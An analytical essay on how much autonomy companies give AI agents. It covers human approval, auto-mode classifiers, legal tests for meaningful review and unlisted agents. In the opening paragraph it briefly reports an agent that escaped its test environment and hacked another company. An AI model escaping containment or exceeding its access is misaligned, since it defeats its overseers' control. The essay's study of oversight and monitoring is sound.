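Most other examples are of companies that limit autonomy from the start. Business Standard describes businesses restricting what agents can do and which systems they can access, partly because of incidents such as an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in July and hacked another AI company. *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reports that TM Forum, which promotes level 4, has also urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions. Research cited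 by Telecoms Tech News found that none of 50 operators had removed the human reviewer for exceptional cases. These limits may well last, but they show companies being cautious about granting autonomy, not withdrawing it.

Cancelled projects are also ambiguous evidence about the trajectory. Gartner, a research firm, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. This is a forecast, so it doesn't show how many projects companies have cancelled. Cancelling a project before launch doesn't reduce the autonomy of any agent already in use, and a company may replace a failed agent with a more autonomous one.

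Reducing an agent's autonomy can be hard even when the setting is easy to change. In the hypothetical week used earlier, the retailer's staff approved 100 large refunds. Suppose raising the limit from $100 to $500 cuts that to ten, and the retailer moves most of the approvers to other jobs. A year later it finds that the agent is paying too many false claims. An engineer can restore the $100 limit in a minute, but the remaining staff would have ten times as many refunds to approve, and customers used to instant payment would have to wait days. The retailer might settle for a $400 limit. If it had kept the approvers trained and available, it could have returned to $100, but it would have given up much of the saving that made the higher limit attractive.

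### Who chooses the total

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that need not follow from capability. They are right about any single agent. With auto mode, for example, Anthropic changed how much its users have to approve without needing a new model.

But the switch also shows that the person who makes the choice may not be the one affected by it. The retailer's engineers might find their coding agent working differently because of a decision at another company. The support, software and warehouse teams could also each make a reasonable choice about their own agents without anyone deciding how much of the whole business should run without people. Feng and colleagues show that less autonomy is possible, but we don't yet know whether organisations will choose it.

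Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give reasons to expect people to stay in control. They compare AI with electricity and other technologies that took decades to spread because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, and they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense. They count auditing, monitoring and limits on access as forms of control, along with approval of individual actions. On this view, the retailer's engineers could approve fewer commands each year and still be in control.

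The slow progress in telecoms and the caution in the Infosys survey support their account. The speed of change in coding is harder to reconcile with it, at least for that field, since one company replaced manual approval as the default within a single product cycle. Their argument also depends on errors being visible and costly to the business that makes them. If the support agent wrongly refuses one honest customer in fifty, the retailer may save money and never learn of the errors.

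Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about the combined effect of many AI deployments. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, vote and take part. As AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions have less need to respond to what people want, and people lose some of their means of correcting those institutions. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and each step can benefit whoever takes it. For example, a retailer that no longer needs support staff also loses employees who might have refused to apply an unfair refund policy.

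This account explains how sensible local choices could produce a result that nobody wanted, and why reversal might get harder over time: a company that cuts its agents' autonomy while its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage. But Kulveit and colleagues are writing about whole societies over a long period. A rise in standing permissions for shell commands is a very small part of what they describe, and it's compatible with a future in which people direct far more software than they do today. The telecom record is little evidence either way, because it measures who runs a network, not whether the operator still answers to its customers and staff.

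### Telling a one-way process from an adjustable setting

An increase in agents' autonomy each year would not show whether companies were adjusting their limits to the evidence. While agents keep improving, a careful company that follows the evidence will keep raising its limits, and so will a careless one that never lowers them. They will act differently only when something gets worse and the careful company lowers its limits.

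Suppose the retailer reviews the support agent's limit every quarter. The table shows two ways it could respond to the same error rates.

| Quarter | Refunds decided wrongly | Limit as an adjustable setting | Limit in a one-way process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | 3% | $200 | $200 |
| 3 | 6% | $100 | $200 |
| 4 | 3% | $200 | $300 |

The two retailers are indistinguishable after two quarters. In the third, the error rate returns to 6%, and only one retailer lowers its payment limit back to $100. By the end of the year, both have the same error rate as in the second quarter, but the retailer that did not lower its limit allows its agent to pay $100 more. In this one-way process, the limit depends on past increases as well as on how well the agent currently works.

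To test whether partial deployments lead to greater autonomy, researchers would need to follow the same deployments over time, including any that are later cancelled. They would need a dated record of every change to a limit, permission or default, including reductions, and the reason for each change. They would also need to know how long each reduction lasted, since a company might restore human approval after an accident and remove it two weeks later. To measure the combined effect of the increases, they would have to count how many cases, such as product returns, agents handle from start to finish without a person.

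Existing data mostly can't answer these questions. Anthropic's figures on turn length come from a changing population of users, and its June figure covers the permissions people have created but not how many they have removed. Many of the respondents to TM Forum's surveys differ from year to year. A score that fell after an operator withdrew some autonomy would be very informative, but operators have little reason to submit a lower score for validation.

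Anthropic may be able to run the quickest test. Its usage records could show how many people who started in auto mode after 14 August have since returned to manual approval, how many did so after something went wrong, and how many of those people were still using manual approval a month later.

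## When human involvement counts as control

Going back to manual approval restores control only if the person approving can change the result. Suppose the retailer's support agent may no longer refuse refunds by itself. When it classifies a $180 claim for a broken coffee machine as invalid, it drafts a refusal, which a clerk must confirm before it is sent. The retailer can now truthfully say that a person confirms every refusal, even if the clerk reads none of them.

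*Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes employers that used software in hiring. Most thought the software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the candidates' scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO concluded that many were in practice using it to make the decisions. In one case study, a manager knows from training that every score needs a review, but concentrates on the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

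The clerk could easily end up doing the same. A mistaken refund costs the retailer money, but the retailer may never learn of a mistaken refusal, so the clerk has more reason to read payments carefully than refusals.

### What the clerk needs

Under the ICO's test, a person must have real influence over a decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. In practice, the person also needs information and time. The table shows what this means for the clerk. In the table, "refusing" means rejecting the agent's proposal.

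| Condition | A clerk who can change the result | A clerk who is merely present |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sees the customer's message, the photos and all past orders | Sees the agent's summary and recommendation |
| Time | Has five minutes for a disputed claim | Has 240 refusals to clear in six hours, or 90 seconds each |
| Competence | Knows the returns policy and has decided claims without the agent | Has only ever confirmed the agent's answers |
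| Authority | Can pay the refund against the agent's advice | Can only send the case back to the agent |
| A real chance of refusing | Loses nothing by disagreeing | Must fill in a form to disagree, but not to agree |

A clerk who lacks any one of these will often leave the agent's answer unchanged. The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because the clerk may have full authority on paper. If the form takes ten minutes, a clerk who overturns six refusals in a shift loses an hour and falls 40 cases behind. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays the regulator's advice that reviewers need to be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the software. The ICO also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software and can't show they have assessed its output.

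A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If the agent wrongly refuses 4 claims in 100, a perfect clerk agrees with it 96% of the time. A clerk who agrees 99.5% of the time corrects at most one in eight of the agent's mistakes. The retailer can tell these two clerks apart only if it knows the agent's error rate, which it could estimate by having someone else decide a sample of claims without seeing the agent's recommendation.

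### Approving commands and approving plans

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on approval in August 2026, when it announced the new default for Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, in which the agent asks to take a single action, such as running a command, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic suggests that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

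The 97% approval rate is weak evidence for this, for the same reason as the clerk's rate of agreement. If only 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, someone who reads every one and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that Claude Code users do disagree with the agent when they have something to disagree about. Plans also meet more of the conditions above. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives before the agent has done much, and the user usually has an opinion about what the agent should build. Permission prompts arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of something else, and each shows only a small piece of the work. But when users reject a plan, it is probably because they want something different, and rarely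 because they have spotted a danger. The 39% is therefore evidence that people influence the direction of the work, but it is little help in judging whether they would notice a harmful step in a plan they liked.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by paying 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

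The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check in auto mode, an AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue or habit probably explains most of the decline. Some of it could also reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since testers who clicked through quickly would have got there sooner. Assigning the position of the dangerous command at random would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

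The setting was artificial in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a careless click put nothing they cared about at risk. A developer might be much more alert to a command that deletes the company's real customer database. But the testers also knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous. In real work, a harmful command may look like a sensible next step, and both people and software might miss more of those.

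Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and customers can give an agent more work if it doesn't keep stopping for approval. The company chose the commands, built the classifier and published the comparison in a product announcement. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted the next day that an automated check is better than constantly asking people, but pointed out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. A fairer or more realistic test could easily change the size of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but it would have to change the figures enormously to reverse their order.

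### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000

Suppose a company's coding agents produce 10,000 prompts in a month and 10 are dangerous. If the rates from the test held, this is how many of the ten would run:

| Who checks | Share stopped | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| A person, on average | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| A person, early in a session | about 17% | 8.3 |
| A person, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 9.5 |
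| The classifier | 89% | 1.1 |
| Both, with either able to stop a command | 89.6% | 1.0 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's results. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Adding a human approver to the classifier would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught 6, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

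Human approval may add very little as a second line of defence, at least for commands like these. But 1.1 dangerous commands a month is still a risk, since one may be enough to delete a database. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with the test if such reviews are rare enough for people to pay attention to each one.

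The calculation leaves out the 9,990 harmless commands. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of them, it would produce about 100 false alarms for every nine dangerous commands it stopped. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the test. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones. This matters because users who see mostly false alarms may learn to approve the dangerous commands as well.

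### Why attention and skill fade

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when engineers automate a chemical plant or a cockpit and leave a person to watch it. Earlier experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Forcing people to keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

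Unlike a quiet control panel, permission prompts give the user constant activity, but the dangerous commands the user is meant to catch are still rare. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a dangerous command, a developer who saw 100 prompts a day would encounter one every ten working days on average.

The second problem Bainbridge identifies is that skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may have lost the skill to run it manually, yet must take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She also reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. The retailer's first clerks will have decided thousands of claims themselves before the agent arrived, but clerks it hires in three years may have decided none.

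Her third problem arises even when the person checking is alert and well practised. A company installs an automatic system because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. If the system uses more information than the person can follow in the time available, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The problem affects some of the retailer's systems more than others. A clerk can check a refund claim by reading it, but an engineer couldn't check the server loop's calculations every 30 seconds.

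Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's experiments. A 2014 meta-analysis tested part of its argument by combining 18 experiments that compared more automated systems with less automated ones. The researchers ranked the systems within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. With more automation, performance improved when the automation worked (+0.51) but got worse when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34).

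Both effects were stronger, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90, in experiments that compared systems that only gather and analyse information with systems that also help to choose the action. Only six experiments made that comparison, and most of the 18 used students, so the exact numbers don't mean much. The experiments measured how well people took over after a breakdown, which is a different task from spotting one wrong answer among many correct ones.

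For the retailer, the result still suggests a simple change to the clerk's screen. The agent could lay out the message, the photos and the order history, and show its recommendation only after the clerk has chosen. The clerk would then keep making decisions instead of reacting to the agent's, and would stay in practice for when the agent stops working. Each case would take longer. Bainbridge suggests a variant that takes less time, in which operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift.

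### Reviewing code when output doubles

Coding agents strain reviewers in a different way, by increasing the amount of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of accepted pull requests per engineer.

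The company hit its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

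People at this company did more reviewing in total than before, but far more code went without human review. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. At the rates above, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed roughly flat, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick fix. This is good news for automated review, but people can undo only the faults they notice, and the researchers had no data on outages or on faults that surface slowly. They studied one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and set no spending limit on its coding tools, and developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. The researchers counted the shift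 in reviewing directly, so it is more certain than its cause or any long-term harm.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development. People other than the change's author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that had no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024 to mid-2026. The rate for AI changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the data by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors produced most of it. Among the heavily automated contributors that the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

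Giving reviewers their own AI tools doesn't obviously solve the problem. A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), tested whether people who used AI for reviewing had less difficulty with the volume, and the results don't support the idea that such tools remove that difficulty. But this is only a correlation, and interviews for the same study suggested that teams swamped with pull requests were the ones adopting AI review, which would hide any benefit.

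He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go live without human review, and track the code that people no longer read. At the company they studied, unread code grew as a side effect of an output target. The retailer would do better to choose which changes go unread. It could let automated review handle changes to the wording of product pages and keep its engineers for changes to payments, which they would then have time to review properly.

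### Whether an automated check raises autonomy, lowers risk or both

Auto mode makes an agent more autonomous for anyone who used to approve each command. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in this mode than under the previous default. How much control a company gives up depends on how carefully the approver was reviewing commands. If a developer was approving everything unread, measured autonomy rises sharply, but people's influence over the result hardly changes.

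The change can also lower risk. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the number of dangerous commands that run falls from 8.6 to 1.1. Anthropic also compared user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may have chosen their mode to suit the task, but it is consistent with the experiment and comes from real work.

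In sessions where nobody was approving commands, the classifier can only add control. Anthropic says 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Two things could cancel the gain. The first is an increase in the number of commands agents run. A person let through about 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so if a company responds to smoother approvals by having its agents run more than about eight times as many commands, more dangerous ones will run in total. Working nine times longer between interruptions is not the same as running nine times as many commands, but an increase of that size is plausible because some customers now leave agents running overnight.

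Approvers also do more than catch dangerous commands. At a rejection rate of 3%, users would reject 300 of the 10,000 prompts, and if they spot danger no better than the testers did, only one or two of those would be dangerous. Many of the rest may be commands that were not dangerous but would have wasted an hour or changed the wrong file. A classifier that looks for irreversible or destructive actions would let those commands through. Users can still step in while the agent works, as experienced users already tend to do, but only if they are watching.

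So a classifier can beat a careless approver on both counts, but not necessarily a careful one. The retailer's clerk is more likely to review carefully than a developer facing a hundred prompts a day, because the clerk sees whole cases written in plain language and reviewing them is the clerk's entire job.

### One refused refund under four sets of rules

Lawmakers also have to decide when a person's involvement is enough to count as control. Suppose the retailer sells in Germany, Britain and California, and the clerk spends three seconds reviewing the coffee machine case before confirming the refusal. Four sets of rules might apply.

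| Rules | Human involvement they look for | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Enough that the decision is not "solely" automated | Since May 2018 |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement in taking the decision | Since 5 February 2026 |
| California: privacy regulations on automated decisions | A person who can interpret the output, analyses it and can change the decision | Since 1 January 2026, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
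| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can effectively oversee | From 2 December 2027 for most listed high-risk uses |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and those to which the person has explicitly consented. Regulators don't read "solely" literally, so a company can't avoid the rule just by adding a clerk. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the rule as covering decisions taken without meaningful human involvement.

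In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million, partly for how it had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that the Dutch authority counted these as automated decisions because no human intervened at all. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber plans to appeal and says that its policies include human reviews. Whether reviews took place is a simpler question than the one in the clerk's case, where everybody agrees that a review did. The authority's earlier draft guidance is more relevant to the clerk's case because, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, it requires reviewers to have real authority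 to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted.

The EU's highest court had already made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a later human step. Its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21) concerned a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse someone a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the support agent's recommendation could count as the decision even though the clerk makes the final click. However, SCHUFA involved two separate companies, and a court might treat steps within a single retailer differently.

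That would help the customer only if the refusal had a legal or similarly significant effect. The refusal doesn't change the customer's legal rights, since the customer can still sue the retailer over a faulty machine. Losing $180 is serious for somebody who can't pay the rent, but for most people it is a nuisance, so Article 22 would probably not cover the ordinary case, even if the clerk had read very little.

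The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The three-second confirmation looks much like the glance at the red candidates, so the refusal would very likely count as automated. The retailer's staff wrote the refund policy and configured the agent, but that isn't enough. The ICO says such work comes long before any real decision about a person and can't alter a specific outcome.

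The consequences are milder than they used to be. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. Otherwise, a company that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. (Rights to an explanation are a separate subject.)

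The retailer can therefore either make the clerk's review real or drop the clerk and give customers a proper way to reach a person, at least for decisions significant enough to fall under the Act. The second option is cheaper and may protect customers better than three seconds of a clerk's attention, but only those who complain will benefit. The ICO's detailed guidance might still change what counts as real review. The regulator published a draft in March 2026, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

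California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. They define that involvement more concretely than the European laws do. A person must know how to interpret the output, must review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The clerk has the authority and perhaps the knowledge, but has analysed nothing, so the agent has substantially replaced a human decision. Even so, the regulations' duties don't apply to the coffee machine refund, because they are limited to decisions about finance or lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, and a shop's refund for a faulty product doesn't naturally belong to any of these.

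**The AI Act.** Article 14 differs from the other three because it concerns how a provider designs a system, regardless of what happens in a particular case. People must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A screen that showed the clerk all the evidence and a working "overturn" button could satisfy much of Article 14 even if the clerk never pressed it.

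These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and handling refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duties also don't apply yet, because an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses.

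The refund therefore falls outside all four sets of rules in most cases, mainly because it isn't important enough. The case would be different if the support agent assessed whether a customer could afford to pay for a $900 sofa in instalments, and the clerk confirmed its refusal just as quickly. SCHUFA concerned this kind of credit refusal, California's list includes lending, and the AI Act classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The storage rule and the server loop fall outside the three privacy laws' tests because they make no decisions about individual people. For those systems, and for most of what the coding agent does, the retailer has to set its own standard for how much a person must see and be able to change.

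## Why many partial deployments can be hard to govern together

The retailer could set a good standard for each of its systems and still have the gift card failure, in which four systems together left customers unable to open cards they had paid for. A reviewer who checked any one of the four would have found it working as intended.

Many partial deployments can be hard to govern together partly because more systems make more work. Unlisted agents and forgotten permissions mostly add to that work, which a company can deal with by hiring more reviewers. Unplanned interactions, dependence on one model and misbehaviour that agents copy from each other are harder to govern, because they only appear when somebody looks at several systems at once. People who review one system at a time won't find these problems, however many reviewers there are.

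### Agents that nobody has listed

Agent sprawl occurs when the number of agents grows beyond what an organisation can list, assign to owners and supervise. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026. Of these, 68% reported high confidence in their view of their organisation's agents, but 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent or workflow in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Unknown agents were most often found in internal scripting environments and on platforms where employees build their own assistants.

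If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents claimed good visibility and also found something they had missed. Both can be true, because a security team that knows about 95 of its company's 100 agents has good visibility and may well discover the other five during the year, while a team that never looks will discover none. The Cloud Security Alliance headlined its press release with the claim that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. That goes further than the survey question, which asked about agents that had been discovered and so were no longer unknown.

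Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The survey is decent evidence that unlisted agents are common, but we can't tell from it how many there are or what they do.

Gartner (2026) forecasts that an average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That is about a ten-thousandfold increase in three years, and Gartner does not give its method in the announcement. The software company Salesforce reports an average of 12 agents per enterprise (as cited in Goryachev, 2026). The forecast could still come true if Gartner counts every small assistant that an employee sets up, because a company with 75,000 employees would need only two per employee. Gartner also reports that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents.

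### What official counts add

The US Defense Department has already reached numbers like these. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks after the department gave them a Google tool that builds an agent from a plain-language description. An official counted 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. That averages about 11 sessions per agent. A popular agent may have thousands a week, so many of the others must hardly have been used. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an article sponsored by Google, later put the total at more than half a million agents.

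The department could count these agents because staff built them all on one platform, but the count doesn't show what each agent is for or whether anyone checks its work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, shortly before the agents arrived. Other staff also test and evaluate AI, and the office was never going to inspect every agent, but three people could hardly have examined even a useful sample.

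The US government's inventory of civilian AI lists use cases, meaning purposes for which agencies use AI, rather than individual agents. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, requires the inventory but calls separate reporting of every instance that relies on a commercial product "impracticable". An agency may therefore report "generating code using AI" once for all its offices, whether they use one coding agent or ten thousand. The guidance exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

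Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI use cases at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year, though some of the rise probably comes from clearer instructions. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risks, such as whether anyone had tested the system beforehand. So even an organisation that keeps a legally required list of its AI uses may know little about them. None of these counts can confirm or refute Gartner's forecast for companies.

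### Why some agents are hard to find

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) explain why an ordinary software inventory misses agents. An employee of the retailer might write a forty-line script that uses a language model to improve product descriptions and then uploads the results. The script has no installer, so it doesn't appear in a list of installed products. It runs under the employee's own account, so its uploads look like the employee's work. It also behaves much like harmless software. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that isn't AI.

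Canale and Soulis tested this on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three AI components and nine ordinary workloads. Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Their own detector, which also checks which outside service a program contacts, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. It detected an agent that ran only now and then in about one scan out of three. If scans ran hourly and their results were independent, it would find such an agent within an eight-hour day about 96% of the time, but it could miss an agent that runs once and disappears. Canale and Soulis built both the detector and the test, and say the test is too small to rank detectors.

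They also argue that agents make unapproved software grow faster, because agents write scripts and start other tools, including more agents. In their model, the number of such tools grows exponentially if they reproduce faster than the organisation removes them. Suppose the retailer has 100 unlisted tools of this kind, and every ten of them produce one more each month. If staff remove 5% a month, the total grows by about 5% a month and reaches 180 after a year. If staff remove 15%, it falls to 54. Nobody has measured these rates in a real company, so the model is useful only for identifying what a company would need to measure.

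### Permissions that outlast their purpose

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents said their organisations review agents' permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retire them. The alliance calls the result "retirement debt". Teams have to set up an agent properly for it to work, but they have less immediate reason to retire it, because an unneeded agent rarely causes trouble as soon as its project ends.

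Suppose the retailer's marketing team creates an agent in November to plan holiday discounts and lets it read a folder of past orders, which contains product names and prices. The campaign ends in January, the employee who ran it moves to another team, and the agent's account stays open. In March the coding agent changes the shop's software so that the same folder also stores customers' addresses. The old agent can now read those addresses, although nobody has changed its permissions.

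The approval in November and the change in March were both sensible. A yearly review of permissions might not catch the problem either, because the entry still reads "past orders, read only" and the reviewer would have to know what the folder contains now. Closing the account in January would have been much easier.

### Interactions nobody reviewed

The number of possible pairs among *n* systems is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Each system can pair with *n* − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. The last column of the table assumes that each system actually interacts with six others.

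| Systems | Possible pairs | Pairs that interact, at six per system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 36 |
| 150 | 11,175 | 450 |
| 256 | 32,640 | 768 |

Most pairs of systems never interact, because they share no data, customers, equipment or money. The retailer's storage rule, for example, has nothing to do with an agent that schedules warehouse shifts. Counting every possible pair, which is often done as a warning, therefore exaggerates the problem. A company that grows from 12 systems to 150 has 12.5 times as many systems and 169 times as many possible pairs, but if each system interacts with a fixed number of others, the pairs that matter grow only in proportion to the number of systems. If that number is six, 150 systems form 450 such pairs, which a team could review in a few months.

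The team would first have to work out which 450 they are. Links that engineers build on purpose, such as one agent sending tasks to another, are easy to list. The coding agent and the storage rule had no such link. They began to interact on the day of the release, only because the coding agent happened to put gift card images in a folder that the rule monitored. The failure also needed all four systems. A review of every pair might have found that the rule could close the images, but probably not that the support agent would then pay refunds all afternoon. With 150 systems there are 551,300 possible groups of three, which is too many to review.

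In TechTarget's *The push is on to build the autonomous enterprise*, Jaikumar Ganesh, who led work at Uber on predicting arrival times, explains that the predictions affected a separate automated system, the marketplace that balances riders and drivers. Engineers therefore had to study the two together, which they could do because they knew about the link.

### Perrow and the reply to him

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such failures after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises the two properties that, in his theory, make a system prone to them. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators can't immediately see or understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others,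 leaving little time to step in. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called these accidents "normal", by which he meant inevitable rather than frequent, according to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*.

Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The retailer's storage rule, which made the gift cards disappear, is also a safety feature.

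Researchers at Berkeley answered with studies of organisations that run hazardous technology with very few accidents. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* describes the 1991 paper by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini that set out this work. It drew on air traffic control, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers and a Californian electricity grid, all far more reliable than theory predicted. The researchers credited habits such as treating safety as a shared goal, learning from near misses, keeping backups and letting people on the spot make decisions. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1998) grants that the opposing idea of normal accidents appears well grounded in both experience and theory.

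In an exchange that Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) summarise, Perrow maintained that such accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices.

Dulac and colleagues criticise both sides, and their argument is the most useful for the retailer. They say the Berkeley group had studied systems that weren't tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers separated its parts. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how controllers hand over aircraft between sectors, and kept planes far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can often make a system safer by removing connections instead of adding backups. Engineers can also limit the effects of an accident without predicting every cause, as they do by equipping ships with lifeboats.

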